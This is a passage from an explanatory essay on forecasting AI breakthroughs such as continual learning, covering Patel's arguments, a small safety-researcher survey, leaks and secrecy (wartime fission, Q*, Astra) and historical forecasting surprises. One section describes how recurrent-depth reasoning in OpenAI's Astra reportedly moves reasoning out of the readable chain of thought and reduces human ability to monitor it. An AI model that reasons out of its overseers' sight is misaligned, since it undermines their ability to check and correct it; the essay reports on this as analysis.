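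Patel argues that people don't need to practice every program they might use, because they learn what they need on the job. If models could soon learn that way, the laboratories would have no reason to spend money training them on individual programs in advance. He takes the spending as a sign that the laboratories expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job, in which case AGI would not be imminent.

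One objection Patel considers is that the training is meant to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century, and adds that such a researcher would not need PowerPoint skills. A commenter on the essay replied that automated coders would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the problem were 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, a few years of normal progress followed by a large acceleration could compress the remaining 5 to 15 years into 1 to 3.

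The other objection is that teaching a common skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to a workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that one could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that nobody will build a separate training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for its next small task.

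His point about jobs is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that the companies expect no breakthrough. Suppose a company pays $10 million for spreadsheet environments, and the improved model brings in an extra $2 million a month. The company recovers its money in five months, so its managers would be right to buy even if they were certain that a human-like learner would arrive in a year. They might also buy if they thought there was an even chance of a breakthrough in three months and otherwise expected two years of sales, because the expected income would be 0.5 × $6 million + 0.5 × $48 million, or $27 million.

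These figures are invented, but the companies do seem to earn money quickly from better models. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and above $4 billion by July. A company that stopped training skills while it waited for a breakthrough would lose customers to rivals that kept training them. A company that expects a breakthrough is therefore about as likely to train skills as one that doubts it, unless it expects the breakthrough within months. A contract for training environments that would pay off only after five years would be much better evidence for Patel's view.

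Firms also hedge against AGI arriving later than they expect. When Amodei returned to Patel's podcast in February 2026, they discussed why a company that thinks AGI is imminent doesn't buy more computing power. An argument like the one about skill training applies here, because a company that bought as if AGI were certain by a given year could go bankrupt if it came two years later. Managers who are unsure of the date will spend less on a breakthrough, and more on ordinary improvements, than their researchers who believe AGI is near would.

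Patel's later account of the laboratories' thinking weakens his argument from their conduct. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he describes the skill training as a research bet. The companies train skills because they hope that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving ability, including the ability to learn quickly within a session. If context windows then grew long enough to hold an employee's first six months on the job, nobody would need to update the weights.

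He doubts that the bet will pay off. Models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary computer programs, even though it is easy to check whether they have completed a task such as placing an online order. He thinks this is partly because a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all tried its checkout. Nobody can rerun an election or a new business a thousand times either. He also quotes Amodei's explanation that a model may do worse on long texts if its developers trained it on short ones. This makes a context window of 100 million words look harder to achieve than it did in July 2025.

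Patel and Douglas may disagree less than they seem to. In the December essay, Patel put dates on the sequence he had predicted in June. He wrote that the laboratories would probably release an early version in 2026 and that learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years. If Douglas meant a useful first product, their forecasts were nearly the same.

### A survey of safety researchers

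Surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered a forecast. A 2026 series of online essays on continual learning included answers from nine of the AI safety researchers surveyed for it. The five who gave their names were two doctoral students, an undergraduate who was also a research fellow, a researcher at METR, and a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies AI risks. None of the five listed an AI company as an employer, so their answers show what informed people outside the laboratories thought, not what people inside them knew.

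Seven people estimated the probability that continual-learning agents would be in wide use within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six answered whether the first transformative AI systems (roughly, those able to do most of the world's full-time jobs) would be continual learners, and four thought it more likely than not. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

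The survey had so few respondents that the majority on the first question would have flipped if two people had answered differently. The writers call the survey fairly low-effort. Its definition of continual learning required lasting updates during use, which drew two objections in the comments that this seemed to exclude a model that writes new skills down for itself. One respondent suggested that continual learning might be much closer than the writers imagined, because AI systems working inside companies may already share a good deal through code and written skill files.

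Another respondent gave a 40% probability to wide use within three years, and about 65% to working prototypes, even if cost, reliability or security still prevented wide use.

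## Rumours, leaks and silence

Public discussion of a capability could also suggest that it is not imminent. A company that had solved continual learning would want to keep the solution from its rivals, so if researchers at several companies discuss the problem freely in interviews, probably none of them has solved it. On this view, a breakthrough is to be expected when the experts stop talking about the problem. The best-known example of this reasoning comes from nuclear physics.

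### The missing fission papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov was a nuclear physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. Two years earlier, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. When he looked through foreign journals for new work on this splitting, called fission, he found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. Flyorov concluded that physicists there were still studying fission in secret and trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to build one too.

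He was right that the papers had stopped on purpose. The historian Weart describes how in *Scientists with a secret*. In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchange their results privately and delay publication. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if others published first, they might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. That April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible.

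Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. The Americans continued until June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published a result they did not realise was the first step towards making plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within a few weeks a committee of physicists was censoring all American publications on fission.

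This silence was informative for three reasons. Fission had been an active field, so an absence of papers needed explaining. Flyorov also knew whose papers to expect, and it was unlikely that Fermi, Joliot and their competitors had all lost interest in the most exciting subject in physics. And the papers stopped abruptly, whereas they usually tail off gradually when a field runs out of ideas. The American silence was probably the most informative, since scientists in the warring countries withheld anything remotely military, but the United States did not enter the war until December 1941.

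Flyorov could not tell from the silence how close anyone was to a bomb. German physicists were as quiet as the Americans, but they had wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and they never obtained enough deuterium, the rare alternative. The Americans achieved a chain reaction about eight months after Flyorov's letter and tested a bomb in July 1945, five years after their papers stopped.

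He was also not Stalin's only source. Högselius and Klüppelberg point out in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from his scientists as well as to intelligence reports. Silence on its own can be ambiguous. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books mentions a claim that the Soviets also read meaning into the lack of any American response to Flyorov's 1940 discovery. It adds a more mundane explanation, that Stalin had a pact with Hitler at the time.

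### Q*, Strawberry and o1

AI companies have been worse at keeping secrets than Breit's committee. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Two anonymous sources said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that researchers were very optimistic about the new model because it could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils. The same source said that some at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do.

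In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had previously been called Q*. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. People generally take o1 to be the result of the project, and it came out ten months after Q* was first reported.

The leaks were right that OpenAI had made important progress on mathematical reasoning. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) notes that o1 was the first AI system to outscore human experts on a set of very hard science questions, on which the best model in June 2023 had barely beaten chance. But nothing about o1 supported the rumours of a threat to humanity. The letter is also in doubt. *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* (The Decoder) reports that a source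 told The Verge the board never received one.

Outsiders tried to work out Q*'s method from its name. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, a forum post from the time, repeats the guess that Q* combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path. OpenAI later said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but did not mention A*. Another report covered that week came much closer to describing o1. According to The Decoder, The Information had reported that Ilya Sutskever started a project in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power for each answer, as o1 does.

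Someone who read the Q* reports in 2023 and expected AI to reason much better within two years would have been right, but AGI did not arrive in that time. The case also counts against the idea that breakthroughs stay quiet. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the public knew that the project existed, what it was for and roughly why people inside were excited. This does not show that leaks are usually so informative, since people remember Q* partly because o1 followed.

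### A rumour about continual learning

Two months before the Q* report, an anonymous account on X had announced that "AGI has been achieved internally". Altman repeated the line on Reddit and then explained that he was joking. In early January 2026, another anonymous account claimed that a solution to continual learning already existed.

A user of an online forum asked whether to believe the claim, which he had found through a link from a well-known AI researcher. He guessed that it was well informed, but was puzzled that so few people were paying attention. Someone replied that the account that posted it was notorious for making things up and that readers should ignore it. This is a good objection, because an account that constantly posts sensational claims would have posted this one whether or not it was true, so the post's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The researcher's link adds evidence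 only if the researcher had reason to trust the claim, and a link alone does not show that.

The Q* report was much stronger evidence, even though its sources were also anonymous. Reuters knew who its two sources were, asked OpenAI for comment and told readers what it could not confirm.

Another reader, who did not rely on the account's record, argued that a company that had fully solved continual learning would be under great commercial pressure to release it. It could charge more than $10,000 a month for an AI that worked like a remote employee, or raise money at a higher valuation. He guessed that the companies had made some progress but had not solved the problem. Frozen weights were still the norm ten months later, which fits his guess better than the rumour, though a company might have had a solution and kept it secret.

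### Whether a company would hide a breakthrough

A company might keep a new AI capability secret for several reasons. An announcement would tell rivals that the problem can be solved, and perhaps where to look. It might also alarm governments into imposing restrictions. If the new system was good enough at AI research, the company could gain more by using it internally than by selling it, and could keep raising money from weaker models in the meantime.

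The company might also have a working system that it cannot sell. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that each installation could be so expensive and need so much expert attention that the company would have to run a consulting business to support it. The man who had made the commercial argument replied that a system in need of a maintenance crew had not fully solved continual learning, since a capable learner should be able to maintain itself. A further reply was that the obstacle might be computing power instead. If continual learning took about as much computing power as training a large model, a company could do it for its own model but not for every customer. A company might also hesitate to sell even a frozen copy of a model that had been learning in its offices, because the copy could reveal what the model had learned.

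The people in this discussion disagreed mostly about which stage counts as arrival. The commercial argument gives little reason to expect news of a first demonstration, such as a costly system that engineers keep running inside a company. It is much stronger for a working product, because a company that could sell one but didn't would give up a great deal of money while its rivals caught up.

Secrecy also depends on employees. The Decoder reports that staff had been passing around a demonstration of Q* for several weeks before the press heard of it, and journalists soon had the names of the two researchers behind it. A large project needs many people, who change jobs and talk to friends. Secrets may become easier to keep if AI systems take over more of the research, since a company can monitor its software far more closely than its staff.

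OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. One wrote that the company had implied he leaked its intellectual property, and that he had never done so. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees talk less to outsiders for fear of losing their jobs.

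A company could probably hide a breakthrough for months but not for years. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player months before the public heard about it. Delays of this length matter less for a two-year forecast than for judging what laboratories have today, because most of what a company was hiding at the start of the two years would be public by the end.

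### The disputed report about Astra

A company can also talk openly about what a model does without disclosing how it works. OpenAI had already announced its next model, Astra, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026. According to the report, a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its "thinking" visible.

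Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which safety researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why the models need it. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and a hard question can take more steps than that. The model can write down an intermediate result, read it back in at the first layer and continue. With recurrent depth, the technique in the report, the model passes its internal state through the same layers again without turning it into words, so it can do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

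OpenAI disputed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom the press had named as one of the two researchers behind Q*, replied on 2 September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he blamed confused reporting and wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was less than twice that of GPT-4. That seems to rule out a very long loop, but not a short one. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) notes that he did not deny that the model was deeper. It also quotes a safety document in which OpenAI acknowledges that people are substantially less able to monitor Astra's chain of thought. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI explains that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that nobody had intended this.

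Understanding AI described the change in design as a fact that October. But the technology site Sify cites the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who points out that nobody has publicly confirmed that looping is why Astra's reasoning is hard to follow. He thinks the connection is much weaker than some headlines suggested. The leak was accurate about the loss of transparency and may have been accurate about the cause.

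It gave almost no warning, since OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. People had been discussing the technique for far longer. Raschka notes that it has appeared in research papers for years, and when the scenario *AI 2027* described a version of it, some critics said the scenario misled readers with a hypothetical technology. If OpenAI does use the technique, the company quietly adopted an idea that researchers had debated in public for years. Continual learning could arrive the same way. Many candidate methods are already in published papers, and a company could keep secret which of them works in a very large model.

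### When silence is normal

Flyorov noticed the missing papers because physicists normally published their results. AI companies do so less and less. In April 2025 seven current and former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarises the report, which described tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made its own Gemini models look bad.

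"Attention Is All You Need", which Google researchers published in 2017, describes the transformer, the design on which nearly all large language models are based. The paper is a major exception to the rule that real breakthroughs stay quiet, because any rival could read it. Publishing it hurt Google commercially, which helps to explain why the company became more careful. One current researcher there could not imagine Google publishing the paper today.

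A laboratory's silence about a subject is weaker evidence of an imminent breakthrough if the laboratory is usually silent. In an invented example, a laboratory that publishes almost everything has a 0.5 probability of going quiet about a subject if it is near a breakthrough and a 0.05 probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so silence raises a 10% prior to about 53%. For a laboratory that holds back most of its work, the corresponding probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8. The ratio is then about 1.1, and silence raises the same prior to only about 11%. The leading AI companies today are more like the second laboratory.

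Such rules also affect what readers can learn from the papers that do appear. Google published its Nested Learning work later in 2025, after the tougher vetting had begun. Its managers may have thought the method would not help competitors much or was old enough to share. Either would be a reason to doubt that the paper contains Google's best work on continual learning, though outsiders can't tell whether better work exists.

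The press can be silent about an advance even when nobody is hiding it. In November 2024, two months after o1 came out, Sutskever suggested that progress from simply building bigger models was slowing, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which beat previous records on several difficult tests by more than ten percentage points. Lovely observes that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks. A forecaster who relied on the general press would have missed it.

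Some silences in AI would still be worth noticing. If a group that regularly published on continual learning suddenly stopped, while its members stayed at the company and the company kept hiring people for the same work, that would resemble what Flyorov saw. It would suggest that the company valued the work, but as in 1942, it would be little help in predicting how soon the work would succeed.

### Why talk and silence cannot both raise the probability

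Someone who wants to believe a breakthrough is near can find support in either talk or silence. Some people who took Anthropic's hopeful remarks as a sign of inside knowledge might have read just as much into silence.

If a surge in discussion raises the probability of a breakthrough, the absence of a surge must lower it, so the two cannot both be signs that a breakthrough is near. In the earlier example of a hundred topics, ten were close to a breakthrough. Eight of those were among the 44 topics with a surge, and two were among the 56 without one. The absence of a surge therefore lowers the probability from 10% to 2/56, or about 3.6%.

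The prior is the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is. Here, 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% = 10%. If both a surge and its absence raised the estimate above 10%, the forecaster should have started above 10%.

Anyone who believes that breakthroughs are kept quiet has to treat a surge in discussion as evidence against one being near. Suppose a surge has a probability of 0.3 when a breakthrough is near, because companies tell their staff to say nothing, and 0.5 when it is not. The table compares this view with the earlier one, again starting from a 10% probability that a breakthrough is near.

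| View (illustrative) | After a surge | After no surge |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders let progress slip (0.8 and 0.4) | 18% | 3.6% |
| Companies hide progress (0.3 and 0.5) | 6.3% | 13.5% |

Even for someone who holds the second view, silence is only a modest sign, because most quiet topics are quiet for ordinary reasons.

Talk and silence can both be signs that a breakthrough is near only if they are of different kinds. A forecaster might expect executives to sound more hopeful before a breakthrough while their researchers stop publishing details. Amodei behaved a little like this when he praised Claude's programming but would not say why it was so good. If this combination has a 50% probability when a breakthrough is near and a 20% probability when it is not, seeing it would raise the estimated chance of a near breakthrough from 10% to about 22%.

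But the forecaster must then accept that anything else lowers the probability, on average to about 6.5%. That includes hopeful statements from executives whose researchers keep publishing. This is closer to what the public saw of continual learning in 2025, when Amodei made his hopeful remark and Google published its paper on Nested Learning.

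## Capabilities that arrived sooner than expected

Some capabilities have arrived soon after well-informed people said they were far away. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The five cases discussed here are famous because they were surprising, so they can't show how often this happens. They are still useful because people recorded what they expected, which lets us check whether an attentive outsider could have made better predictions.

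AI forecasters know two of these cases, powered flight and nuclear energy, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, uses them to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not foresee it.

### Powered flight

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed into the Potomac River immediately after launch. Two days later a New York Times editorial estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), published by EAA, an American association of aircraft builders, quotes the editorial's reasoning, which assumed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to learn to fly well and a bird with no wings ten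 thousand. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

Langley failed again that December. Exactly a week before the Wrights' flight, the newspaper advised him to stop wasting his time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). Both editorials were outsiders' comments on one man's failure and contained no information about anyone else's progress. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article from the time, was more sensible. It described the hostile newspaper comment as more regrettable than the crash and pointed out that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

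In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, or so he recalled in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. *Great Aviation Quotes* includes the speech, in which he said the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction. The story may have been embellished, since he told it seven years later in an acceptance speech, and he had not given up prediction. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, he stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Less than two weeks later Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris, though his aeroplane was far less manoeuvrable than the Wrights'.

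If Wilbur did make the remark in 1901, he made it privately, so it is evidence of what he knew rather than of public discussion. The public could have read about the brothers' 1900 experiments in a short article that Wilbur had supplied to a German ballooning magazine. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain who built gliders as a hobby, read it and by 1901 was writing to Octave Chanute, an American engineer in close touch with the Wrights. According to Dayton History Books, French belief in flying machines was then at its lowest, and revived only when Chanute described the Wrights' work in a speech in Paris. A French aeronautical journal printed the speech in April 1903.

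A reader of that journal could have learned that the brothers were controlling a glider in the air and mainly still had to power it. They had made more than 700 glides in 1902. That was reason to expect powered flight within a few years, though not in December. But well-informed people could also be far too optimistic. Around the start of 1906, by Wilbur's account, Ferber and two other aviation enthusiasts, Ernest Archdeacon and Alberto Santos-Dumont, predicted that France would surpass the Wrights' flights within three months, but it still hadn't two years later.

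Public discussion of the aeroplane also lagged behind its invention. The Wright brothers' longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* recounts that by October 1905 they had a practical machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, and that the press and public still hadn't heard of them. They did not fly in public until 1908.

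### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped for power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He meant the method physicists then had, which was to fire particles at atoms. He was right about that method, because nearly all the particles missed and the experiment used far more energy than it released. Yudkowsky presents the remark as one about energy from fission, but nobody knew of fission in 1933.

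Leo Szilard, who later tried to organise the physicists' silence, read about the speech in The Times. By his own account it annoyed him, and within weeks he thought of a way round the difficulty. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. The eightieth round alone would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

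In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

The reactor of 1942 first ran nine years and three months after Rutherford's speech. He would have been correct to say in his speech that atomic power was not coming within two years, although his actual remark is famous as a blunder. The reactor was only a first demonstration. It ran at about half a watt on its first day, and no nuclear power station supplied a public electricity grid until 1954.

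Fermi made his own forecast closer to the event. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This figure also comes from memory. Szilard recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. The question was whether uranium would release enough neutrons, which physicists could measure, and Fermi was soon doing the measurements himself. His ten per cent was too low but not absurd. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that useful nuclear energy was probably fifty years off, if possible at all, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

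A newspaper reader in 1933 could not have foreseen a nuclear chain reaction, because fission had not been discovered and Szilard's idea was about to become secret. By the spring of 1939, journals had published both the discovery of fission and the Paris group's estimate of the number of neutrons it released, so anyone who followed physics could have concluded that a chain reaction was a serious possibility within several years. Physicists had stopped publishing such papers by the time the chain reaction was less than two years away.

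### Go

The computer methods that had beaten the best chess players did not work well for the board game Go, because it has so many possible moves. In May 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms. He said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions.

Coulom had good reasons for this estimate. His program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a professional that March, but only with a four-stone head start. Programs had been winning with that handicap since 2012, so the most visible measure of progress had hardly moved in two years. The best programs chose moves by playing out huge numbers of partly random games from the current position, and nobody knew how to make that approach much stronger quickly.

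Two papers that December described neural networks trained on records of human play to predict the next move, instead of programs that search through possible games. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh, reported predicting up to 44% of moves correctly, a record at the time. Ten days later, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), by Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, reported 55%, about as good as a strong amateur. Without any search, their network played about as well as a leading search program that simulated a million positions per move.

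Two of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo combined such a network with a search. A second network estimated which side was winning, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. DeepMind didn't announce the match until it published the method in January 2016. In March, 22 months after Coulom's estimate of ten years, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

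The January announcement should have been a warning, but many people still expected Lee to win. Lee had studied the games against Fan Hui and predicted that he would lose at most one game. Those games were from October, and the program had five more months to improve before it played him.

### Mathematics

The forecasts about flight, fission and Go were all offhand. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organised a much more careful forecasting effort. His group paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each test. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reported that summer in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the actual score was 50.3%, a rise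 more than seven times as large as predicted. The forecasters had not expected scores to reach that level until 2025.

Laziness and the contest's software, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, do not fully explain the forecasters' error. Steinhardt had paid another group with a good record about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score, without those limits. The June 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had put only a 25% chance on a higher score four years later. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own distribution, agreed in the comments that his prediction was quite poor.

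Steinhardt thinks AI researchers would probably have done worse than the crowd. He had no advance predictions from them to check, but he was surprised in 2021 that the crowd expected more than 50% by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

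Two facts make the miss look less severe. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate with a deadline one day earlier. The forecasters also overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the system.

The forecasters still had reason to allow for a jump. Hardly anyone had tried to solve MATH when they made their forecasts, and a reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the published attempts did not let the model work through a problem in steps. The same reader pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A few examples like that would have justified a much wider range, though not a central estimate of 50%.

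People learned from the surprise. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt says he began registering his own forecasts after the first year. The MATH score in mid-2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, close to the median. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

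In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians that is much harder than most of MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Superforecasters had given the gold-medal result a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

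An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 times, so one such event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. But the superforecasters had also given low probabilities to the results on three other AI tests, including MATH. Across all four results, the average probability was 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did so by less.

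An AI gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was hard to forecast three years ahead, but there was a strong clue a year ahead. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's problems, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later OpenAI and Google each reported 35 points, enough for gold, from models that read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contest's time limit. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own.

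AI systems have since moved on to research problems in mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Software has checked the proofs in many of them, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

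### The fire-alarm argument

The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

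He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be signs, but people will always be able to explain them away, because an AI success can mean either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than it looked. He thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without much general ability. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives Olympiad gold as an example of a possible alarm, if people agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. They never agreed on this, and in 2026 experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive still differed by decades.

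Yudkowsky's explanation of why experts miss breakthroughs matters more for forecasting. He argues that a breakthrough happens when the leading project knows enough, and most experts don't know what that project knows. They also tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard it would be with their current tools. Yudkowsky reckons that in 2017 a single graduate student could do in a week roughly anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Not seeing how to solve a problem feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Coulom's estimate fits this account well, since it was about right for the kind of program he was writing.

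At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said AI would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months, a paper reported scores of up to 70%. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but scores were much closer to 80%.

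One of his readers suggested a model of the problem. Someone rolls a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If each roll is a year, an honest forecaster will correctly say "about twenty years" every year. The chance of success within two years is always 1 − (19/20)², or just under 10%.

The argument is as much a problem for people who say AGI is near as for people who say it is far. Yudkowsky says explicitly that experts also said "fifty years" when the true answer was fifty years or more, so their pessimism is not evidence that a breakthrough is close. By this argument, neither Karpathy's estimate of a decade for continual learning nor Douglas's of one year would deserve much weight, unless one of them knew what researchers on the leading project knew.

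Yudkowsky's historical examples do not support the strongest version of the claim. Wilbur Wright and Fermi made their remarks two or more years before they succeeded, and both later saw success coming. The Wrights applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before they flew under power. Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew what he was doing by the last three months, and that confident predictions may sometimes be possible one or two years ahead. "Imminent" covers that same period here, so what insiders say could still be informative. However, outsiders have difficulty knowing which project is leading and whether its members are saying what they think.

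Katja Grace (2021), who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the one person who wasn't an actor still didn't leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thinks alarms mostly help because they wake people who are asleep, give people an excuse to go and look, or mean that somebody in authority will be angry if they stay.

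Grace also doubts that people need an alarm. Scientists became worried about the ozone layer and the first genetic engineering experiments without any single event that convinced everybody. A few people risked embarrassment by raising the problem early, others investigated, and concern grew with the evidence. She agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of looking silly makes people too relaxed, and she wants them to correct for it. But she expects the evidence about AGI to keep changing until AGI arrives, and she rejects the idea that people should act now merely because no clear signal will ever come.

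Yudkowsky and Grace are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky claims that no event will make everyone agree, which could be true even if attentive people had plenty of evidence. On whether such evidence builds up, the MATH result supports his view better, because the score rose sharply in a single announcement and several groups of skilled forecasters had thought it very unlikely. The Olympiad supports Grace's view, since anyone who looked at the marks for the silver-standard result had a year's notice.

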